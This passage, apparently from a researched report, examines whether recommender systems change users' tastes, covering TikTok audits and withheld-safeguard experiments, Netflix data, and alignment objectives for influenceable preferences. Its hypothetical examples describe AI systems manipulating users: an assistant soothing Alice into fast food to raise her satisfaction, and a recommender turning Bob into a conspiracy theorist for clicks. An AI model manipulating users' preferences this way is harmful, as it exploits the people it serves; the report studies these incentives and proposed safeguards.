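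Most importantly for Russell's claim, the data contain no recommendations, so Rystrøm could not compare people who saw many with people who saw few, or check whether Amazon's software took longer to respond to changing tastes in 2018 than in 1998. Amazon's catalogue, customers and reviewing habits also changed over those twenty years, and the early years contain few observations. Rystrøm writes that the study is no "smoking gun" for manipulation. A rising barrier would be expected if the software were holding people's tastes in place, but it could also come from people reviewing several genres at once and drifting between them more slowly than earlier reviewers did.

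### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Researchers can measure more directly how much effort it takes to leave a topic if they control the user's behaviour and record the feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this at Northeastern University in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the TikTok audit that Ars Technica reported.

Their main innovation was a way to copy an account. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched, then sent the same data from new accounts. To test the method, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. The copies got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. Researchers can therefore make two copies of an account behave differently and attribute any systematic difference between their feeds to that behaviour.

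The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 videos and then scrolled through 200 more in its main feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5% of that feed, compared with 8.5% and 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

In the second phase, copies of the account simulated a loss of interest. Some skipped every video on the topic, and others marked each one "Not Interested", an option that users reach through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video. In a separate test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts with no history. Skipping therefore works slowly, so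 a user who has lost interest in cooking and only skips the videos will still see many of them for a while.

In the third phase, half of these accounts stopped signalling disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which kept signalling:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
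|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The accounts that stopped signalling disinterest also went back to watching every video on the topic, which gave TikTok new evidence of interest. The relapse therefore doesn't show that unwanted topics come back by themselves once a user stops objecting. The audit also had no account that first started watching the topic in the third phase, so it can't show how much of the relapse came from TikTok's record of the old interest and how much from the new viewing.

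The audit could not show a change in a person, because its accounts were scripts that watched or skipped cooking videos according to the researchers' rule. The feed kept showing cooking videos for a time and later returned to them, although the accounts had no tastes. A real person with the same viewing record might have watched the later videos only because TikTok kept offering them. Her behaviour would then be easy to forecast for as long as the feed stayed the same.

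Copying accounts could help researchers tell whether real people's viewing changes because they change or because their feeds do. Researchers could copy a volunteer's TikTok account in January and show her the copy's feed a year later. If she responded to it as she had the year before, changes in her feed would explain most of the change in her viewing during the year. If she skipped what she used to watch, she had changed, whether because of TikTok or for some other reason.

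### Where Netflix's gains come from

A recommender that succeeds by finding what people already like doesn't need to change their preferences. In their Netflix study, Zielnicki and colleagues also examine where the advantage of personalized recommendations comes from. They compare how likely people are to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average subscriber is to watch it without a recommendation, and split the difference into three parts.

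Suppose an average subscriber has a 1% chance of watching a documentary, or 3% if Netflix recommends it. The people Netflix actually picks for the recommendation would have a 10% chance without it and have a 25% chance with it. The gap between 25% and 1% is 24 percentage points:

- 9 points are *selection*, because the people Netflix picked were already more likely to watch (10 − 1);
- 2 points are *exposure*, the effect of recommending the documentary to anyone (3 − 1);
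- 13 points are *targeting*, the extra effect on the people Netflix picked (15 − 2).

Across Netflix's titles, selection makes up 51.3% of the gap on average, exposure 6.8% and targeting 41.9%. The people counted under selection would have watched without a recommendation, so targeting accounts for about 86% of the part that recommendations cause. Under the older matrix factorization method, the three parts would be nearly equal. Newer recommenders seem to have improved mainly by choosing the right people for each title.

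This is good evidence that matching explains much of a recommender's value. It is weaker evidence against Russell's claim, because the model takes people's viewing histories as given. If five years of recommendations had made someone love thrillers, the model would treat that as the viewer's own taste and count the resulting viewing as selection, the largest of the three parts.

The method could detect some changes in principle. Preferences in the model shift after each title watched, so a sports film can raise the predicted appeal of other sports titles. Netflix also varies its recommendations partly at random in order to learn. Researchers could use that variation to find people who watched a sports film only because it happened to appear on their home page, and check whether they later chose more sport than similar people who weren't shown it. But people who chose more sport might simply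 have learned that they enjoy it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the effect of past choices from existing tastes. Their data also cover only 35 days, which is too short to detect a taste that takes a year to form.

### A safeguard that TikTok withheld

Evidence about what a company wants from its recommender rarely becomes public, but in August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a sealed TikTok document, in an article reproduced in the post *The Headline Shook Me*. In 2021 TikTok had changed its algorithm to break up long runs of similar videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting. By early 2022, 90% of American users had the new version. TikTok left a randomly chosen 10%, about 15 million people, on the old one for six months to a year.

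In a March 2023 document, TikTok staff described the decision as a compromise between protecting users and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people who use the app each day, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). They wrote it to review the account of a 16-year-old in the group without the safeguard, who had died by suicide. About 73% of the videos he received in his last two weeks shared themes such as sadness and mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm. The staff thought his searches for songs about loneliness had probably started the pattern. The review can't establish what part the feed played in his death, and TikTok told Congress it did not believe that using the platform had caused anyone to take their own life.

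TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check on whether its safety changes worked as intended. It denied in a court filing that such tests make the app less safe for the people in them, as reported in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

The document shows that TikTok left millions of people without the safeguard while it tested whether a less repetitive feed would drive users away. The company therefore had an incentive to keep feeds repetitive if repetition retained users, but not necessarily to change anyone's tastes, since a repetitive feed may hold people's attention simply because it matches their mood. TikTok had also given the safeguard to most users before the test ended, which suggests that engagement wasn't its only concern.

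The test's length matters more to Russell's argument than its size, because short live tests miss habits that take months to form. Over six months or a year, such a habit would show up in daily use, and a company that kept whichever version did best could unintentionally select for it. TikTok's staff recommended cutting the test to seven days and the group to less than 1% of users to prevent further harm. A shorter test would also have made such selection less likely.

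Nobody outside TikTok seems to know the test's results. Businessweek didn't report them, and two US senators have asked the company for them (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*, 2026). If the safeguard didn't reduce use, TikTok had little to gain from repetition. If it did, TikTok's records may contain much of what a direct test needs, including random assignment, a long exposure and an enormous sample, but they probably lack a period in which both groups saw the same videos. The test was also a poor model for research on people. A former member of TikTok's safety staff told Businessweek that the group was much too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and dangerous content.

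New York's lawsuit against TikTok describes another experiment. The state alleges that in 2023 thousands of users turned on Algo Refresh, a tool that was supposed to reset their recommendations, and that some of them got a version that did nothing. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), TikTok compared how long the two groups stayed on the app and how much advertising revenue they brought in. A product manager had objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

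However objectionable, this design could help distinguish the effects of a changed feed from a change in the users themselves. Everyone in both groups had asked for different recommendations, but only one group got them. If people with the working reset gave up their old topics while those with the placebo kept watching them, the old feed would have been sustaining the habit, rather than a settled taste. If people with a fresh feed instead searched for the same topics and rebuilt their old feed within days, their interest would have outlasted the recommendations, though it would still be unclear whether earlier recommendations had created that interest.

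## How can harmful preference change be told from ordinary learning, and prevented?

Even if TikTok's reset experiment had shown that the app gave its users lasting new interests, it would not have shown that this harmed them. A music teacher changes her pupils' tastes, as does a record shop owner who recommends an unfamiliar album to a regular customer, and people go to both partly for that reason.

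One can judge a change in someone's preferences by what the person wanted before, what they want now, what they would endorse on reflection, or whether the influence was open or bypassed their judgment. These tests often disagree, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Four tests

Judging a recommender by the preferences users had before using it can penalize changes that help them, even though this seems the safest test because the recommender cannot have influenced those preferences yet. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, and one that helped him out of them would fail the test. Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping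 a user's preference where it started has the same drawback.

Judging an influence by what a person wants now fails when the influence itself produced their approval. In another example from the paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up happily eating fast food and approves of the result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

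Preferences can also adjust to a lack of options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. If B's fans in the two-creator example come to prefer A because nobody makes B any more, they too will say they are satisfied. But Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are reasonable. A woman who isn't good enough to play football professionally, and comes to love coaching instead, has also adjusted to what is available.

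The test of reflection can separate some of these cases. The coach would probably stand by her new preference if she thought about where it came from, while the fox might not. The test fails when someone's standards have changed along with their preferences. Suppose a recommender has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and a researcher shows him exactly how it chose his videos. Bob replies that he is grateful because the videos led him to the truth. To reject his answer, the researcher has to claim that his beliefs are false or that the earlier Bob was a better judge, and reflection alone doesn't establish either claim.

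Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) suggests that people making a decision should weigh the values of their past, present and possible future selves. This advice is useful for someone considering parenthood or a new career, but less useful for a recommender, because a system that can influence how a user changes could create a future self that approves of the system.

The last test concerns how a preference was changed rather than what it became. A friend who says an album makes sense on the second listen gives a reason the listener can accept or reject. The simulated recommender that provoked left-wing users with right-wing posts would probably work less well if those users were told why they were seeing the posts. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which self is the better judge, but it can be too strict. A man who hears a song every morning in a café may grow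 to like it without anyone giving him a reason, and nobody has wronged him. The test can also be too lenient. A betting app might openly tell new customers that it gives away free bets so that they will come to enjoy gambling, and some might agree and then lose their savings.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) helps explain why the music teacher seems different. Her student doesn't love the music yet but wants to become someone who does, so the teacher is serving the student's preference about what to prefer. A recommender could likewise ask users for permission to change their preferences. But people also welcome many changes they never asked for, as when a football fan comes across chess and falls in love with it.

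A company that wanted to find harmful changes could still use the tests together. The case for harm is strongest when the person objected beforehand, did not know about the influence, and regrets the change after learning how it happened.

### Whose preferences should count?

To build a system that avoids harmful influence, an engineer has to turn these ideas into something the system can maximize. Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which assigns a value to everything the system does. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function. If θ can change, the same recommendation can be good for one version of a person and bad for another, so somebody has to decide which reward function to use.

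Their main example is Bob, who would never want to see conspiracy videos, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, but who would always want to see them once he had become one. The first video is worth −100 to him, but it converts him, and each later one is worth 100.

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from three videos, so converting him increases its total if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have this kind of objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

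If the system instead scores everything by Bob's final preferences, the first video is also worth 100, so the system has an incentive to convert him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this with training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading the reply, because a persuasive reply can influence its own rating.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him the videos. If he loses interest for some other reason, it will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, ignoring what he now wants. The paper calls this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not solve the problem, because he will give the same answer as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

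Rewarding a system for satisfying someone's initial preferences can also give it an incentive to change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is then unhappy the whole time.

The paper examines five other objectives:

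| What the system maximizes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Value according to the preferences the person would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on those preferences, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| Value according to current preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the system | It may rule out nearly everything except doing nothing |
| The immediate response alone | It can still reward harmful influence, and the system may perform much worse |
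| Value according to one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Only outcomes that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as those of doing nothing | In many cases, only doing nothing qualifies |

The natural preference shifts in Carroll's 2022 simulation are an example of the first row. The last row is the paper's own proposal. A policy passes if, for every state θ that the person could reach:

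expected value of the policy under R_θ ≥ expected value of doing nothing under R_θ

If several policies pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. A clip that tells a football fan how fast chess can be might pass, because knowing this could help him whether or not he comes to love chess. Showing Bob conspiracy videos fails, because his original self objects.

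A better formula is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers describing Bob could also describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson but grows into a pianist who is glad that someone made him go. Most people would welcome that influence, but the numbers alone give no basis for allowing the piano teacher to continue while requiring the recommender to stop. Designers can either avoid nearly all influence or decide which changes are acceptable.

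The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove only that each objective can fail, not that it often would on a real platform. The researchers note that people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without having solved this problem, and hope AI systems can reach similarly acceptable compromises.

### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to keep the recommender myopic, so that it looks only one step ahead. It then has no incentive to convert Bob, because the first video loses 100 and the system doesn't count the later gains. It also can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps to work.

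But some harmful influence brings immediate reward. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a myopic system uses it, while a system with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, according to Carroll and colleagues. A platform can have both clickbait and users like Bob, so shortening the horizon may protect those users but encourage clickbait.

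Myopia also makes a recommender less useful, because it would no longer get credit for suggesting a podcast that someone comes to love after a month. And a company that trains its models myopically can reintroduce the incentive to change users' preferences when it chooses between those models. Context swapping doesn't reliably prevent this.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to let a system plan ahead without rewarding it for changing people. It gets credit for later clicks, but not for the part that it gains by altering the user's preferences. The method has five steps:

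1. Engineers draw a causal influence diagram like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans used, with arrows from recommendations to preferences and from preferences to clicks.
2. They mark the parts of the diagram that the system should not use as a means to its goal. The paper calls these parts *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them.
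3. They remove every arrow through which a recommendation could affect the delicate parts, and keep the rest.
4. They choose a default behaviour, such as recommending at random, and estimate how the user's preferences would develop under it.
5. They train the system on the clicks it would get if preferences developed in that default way, whatever it recommended.

The score for a recommendation is therefore:

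score = expected total clicks, given the recommendation and the preferences the user would have had under the default

In the earlier example with two visits, the user clicks on A with probability 0.4 and on B with probability 0.3, but seeing B once raises B's probability to 0.7. Suppose the default is to show A, which leaves preferences as they are. Judged by those unchanged preferences, showing B twice scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 instead of 1.0, while showing A twice still scores 0.8. The system therefore shows A, and the company gets 0.8 clicks per user instead of 1.0, so the safeguard reduces engagement by a fifth.

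The system can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If a friend gets the user interested in B and the probability rises to 0.7, the engineers can use that figure as the new starting point, and the system will then recommend B. This is an advantage over a model that keeps a person's original interests fixed.

The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but their preferences can still change. If the user slightly prefers B at the start, the system recommends it and the user's interest in it still grows. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. By that definition, the path-specific system changes the user but doesn't intend to.

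Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. But if the content that interests someone most also radicalizes them, a system that predicts their interests well will do harm even if it has no incentive to.

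They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. They marked readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it fine for a service to win loyalty by being good. Before copying the most accurate recommenders, the outer loop scored them as if readers' interests had followed the default course. Interests drifted less than without the safeguard, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Readers' interests still drifted, though even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

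A real platform would find the fourth step much harder. To calculate the score, it would need to know how a user would respond to a recommendation while keeping the preferences they would have had without it. Nobody can observe that combination, and the researchers note that experiments can't identify the effect over several steps without further assumptions. The platform would have to rely on a simulation of its users.

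It would also have to decide whether beliefs are delicate. If they are, the system isn't rewarded for teaching the football fan that chess can be fast, but if they aren't, it could be rewarded for misleading him.

### Training on stated intentions

A company could also ask people what they want before it starts recommending. *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices* (Yang, Sobolev and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 105 undergraduates in New York City. Each student named up to eight podcast topics they wanted to listen to, then subscribed to up to ten podcasts from a ranked list. Half, chosen at random, got a list ranked by popularity, and the other half got one ranked by how well each podcast matched their topics.

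The students then used a podcast app for four weeks. The researchers also randomly varied its home page, which showed either new episodes from each student's subscriptions or a mix that included five other podcasts. Matrix factorization selected these five based on those subscriptions.

Ninety-nine students finished the study. Ranking the sign-up list by students' stated topics raised the share of sign-up subscriptions on those topics by 72.1%. Over the next four weeks, it raised the matching share of subscriptions by 36.5% and of listening time by 24.9%, although students saw the list only at sign-up. Total listening averaged 4.6 hours per student and didn't change significantly, so a company that tracked only engagement would have missed the difference.

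The mixed home page more than doubled the share of listening that went to podcasts the students hadn't subscribed to. It raised satisfaction among students who had signed up with the topic-based list and lowered it among those who had signed up with the popularity list. Yang and colleagues suggest that the software was reinforcing long-term interests in the first group and ignoring them in the second.

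The experiment shows that a single question at the start can bring people's choices closer to their stated intentions for at least a month. It doesn't show whether the students' preferences changed, or whether the topic-based list protected them from any change. It also compared the topic-based list with a popularity list, not with a recommender that had learned from years of each person's behaviour. With 99 people, it could easily have missed a fall in listening large enough to matter to a company.

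Relying on answers from the first day also brings back the problem of lock-in. Someone who signs up wanting business podcasts may later want something else. Asking again would help, but the later answers may reflect what the app has been recommending.

Every day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook's short videos, called Reels, how well a video matches their interests, and it uses the answers to adjust its ranking. According to an automated summary of Meta's engineering post by Endigest, signals such as watch time and likes had identified true interests with a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that about half of the videos they picked out were not good matches. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* says the surveys have improved recommendations, but that bias in the survey sample remains a problem.

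Surveys like these are probably a better guide than clicks to what people want now. But users answer according to their preferences at the time, so a system that planned far ahead to maximize survey scores could gain by making users more generous raters.

### Written instructions to the feed

User controls let people correct a recommender without waiting for a survey. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see (Trattner (2026), *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, an opinion piece by a news recommender researcher). Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines users' instructions with the signals it already uses. Users can also add or remove topics in the list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their behaviour. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your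 Algorithm controls*, reports that an added topic gets extra weight only for a limited period.

Facebook's older "Show more" and "Show less" buttons also have only a temporary effect on ranking, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Such controls can still give the company information that clicks don't. Meta says people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it.

A recommender system may stop following a user's instruction when the user's later behaviour conflicts with it. Trattner imagines someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks for fewer of them and then opens one, the system has to weigh the request against the click. Trattner argues that a request to pause or remove a topic should stay in force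 for a stated period unless the user deliberately cancels it.

The Facebook controls are only weeks old, and most of what is known about them comes from Meta's own description. Trattner writes that the next step is to test whether excluded topics return too early and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer. The TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt such controls, because topics marked "Not Interested" sometimes returned once the account started watching them again.

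European law requires some of what Trattner wants. The Digital Services Act makes platforms explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The European Commission's voluntary guidelines on protecting minors also recommend feedback controls with lasting effects.

Controls help most when a person's wishes differ from what their behaviour suggests. They don't help people who never open the settings, and they do little for Bob, because he would ask for more conspiracy videos. Alice's case is harder because she asked the assistant to ignore her later requests. Under Trattner's rule, reading about burgers wouldn't cancel her request, but deliberately changing the setting would. The rule protects her from a careless click and lets her change her mind, but it can't ensure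 that the system didn't influence that change.
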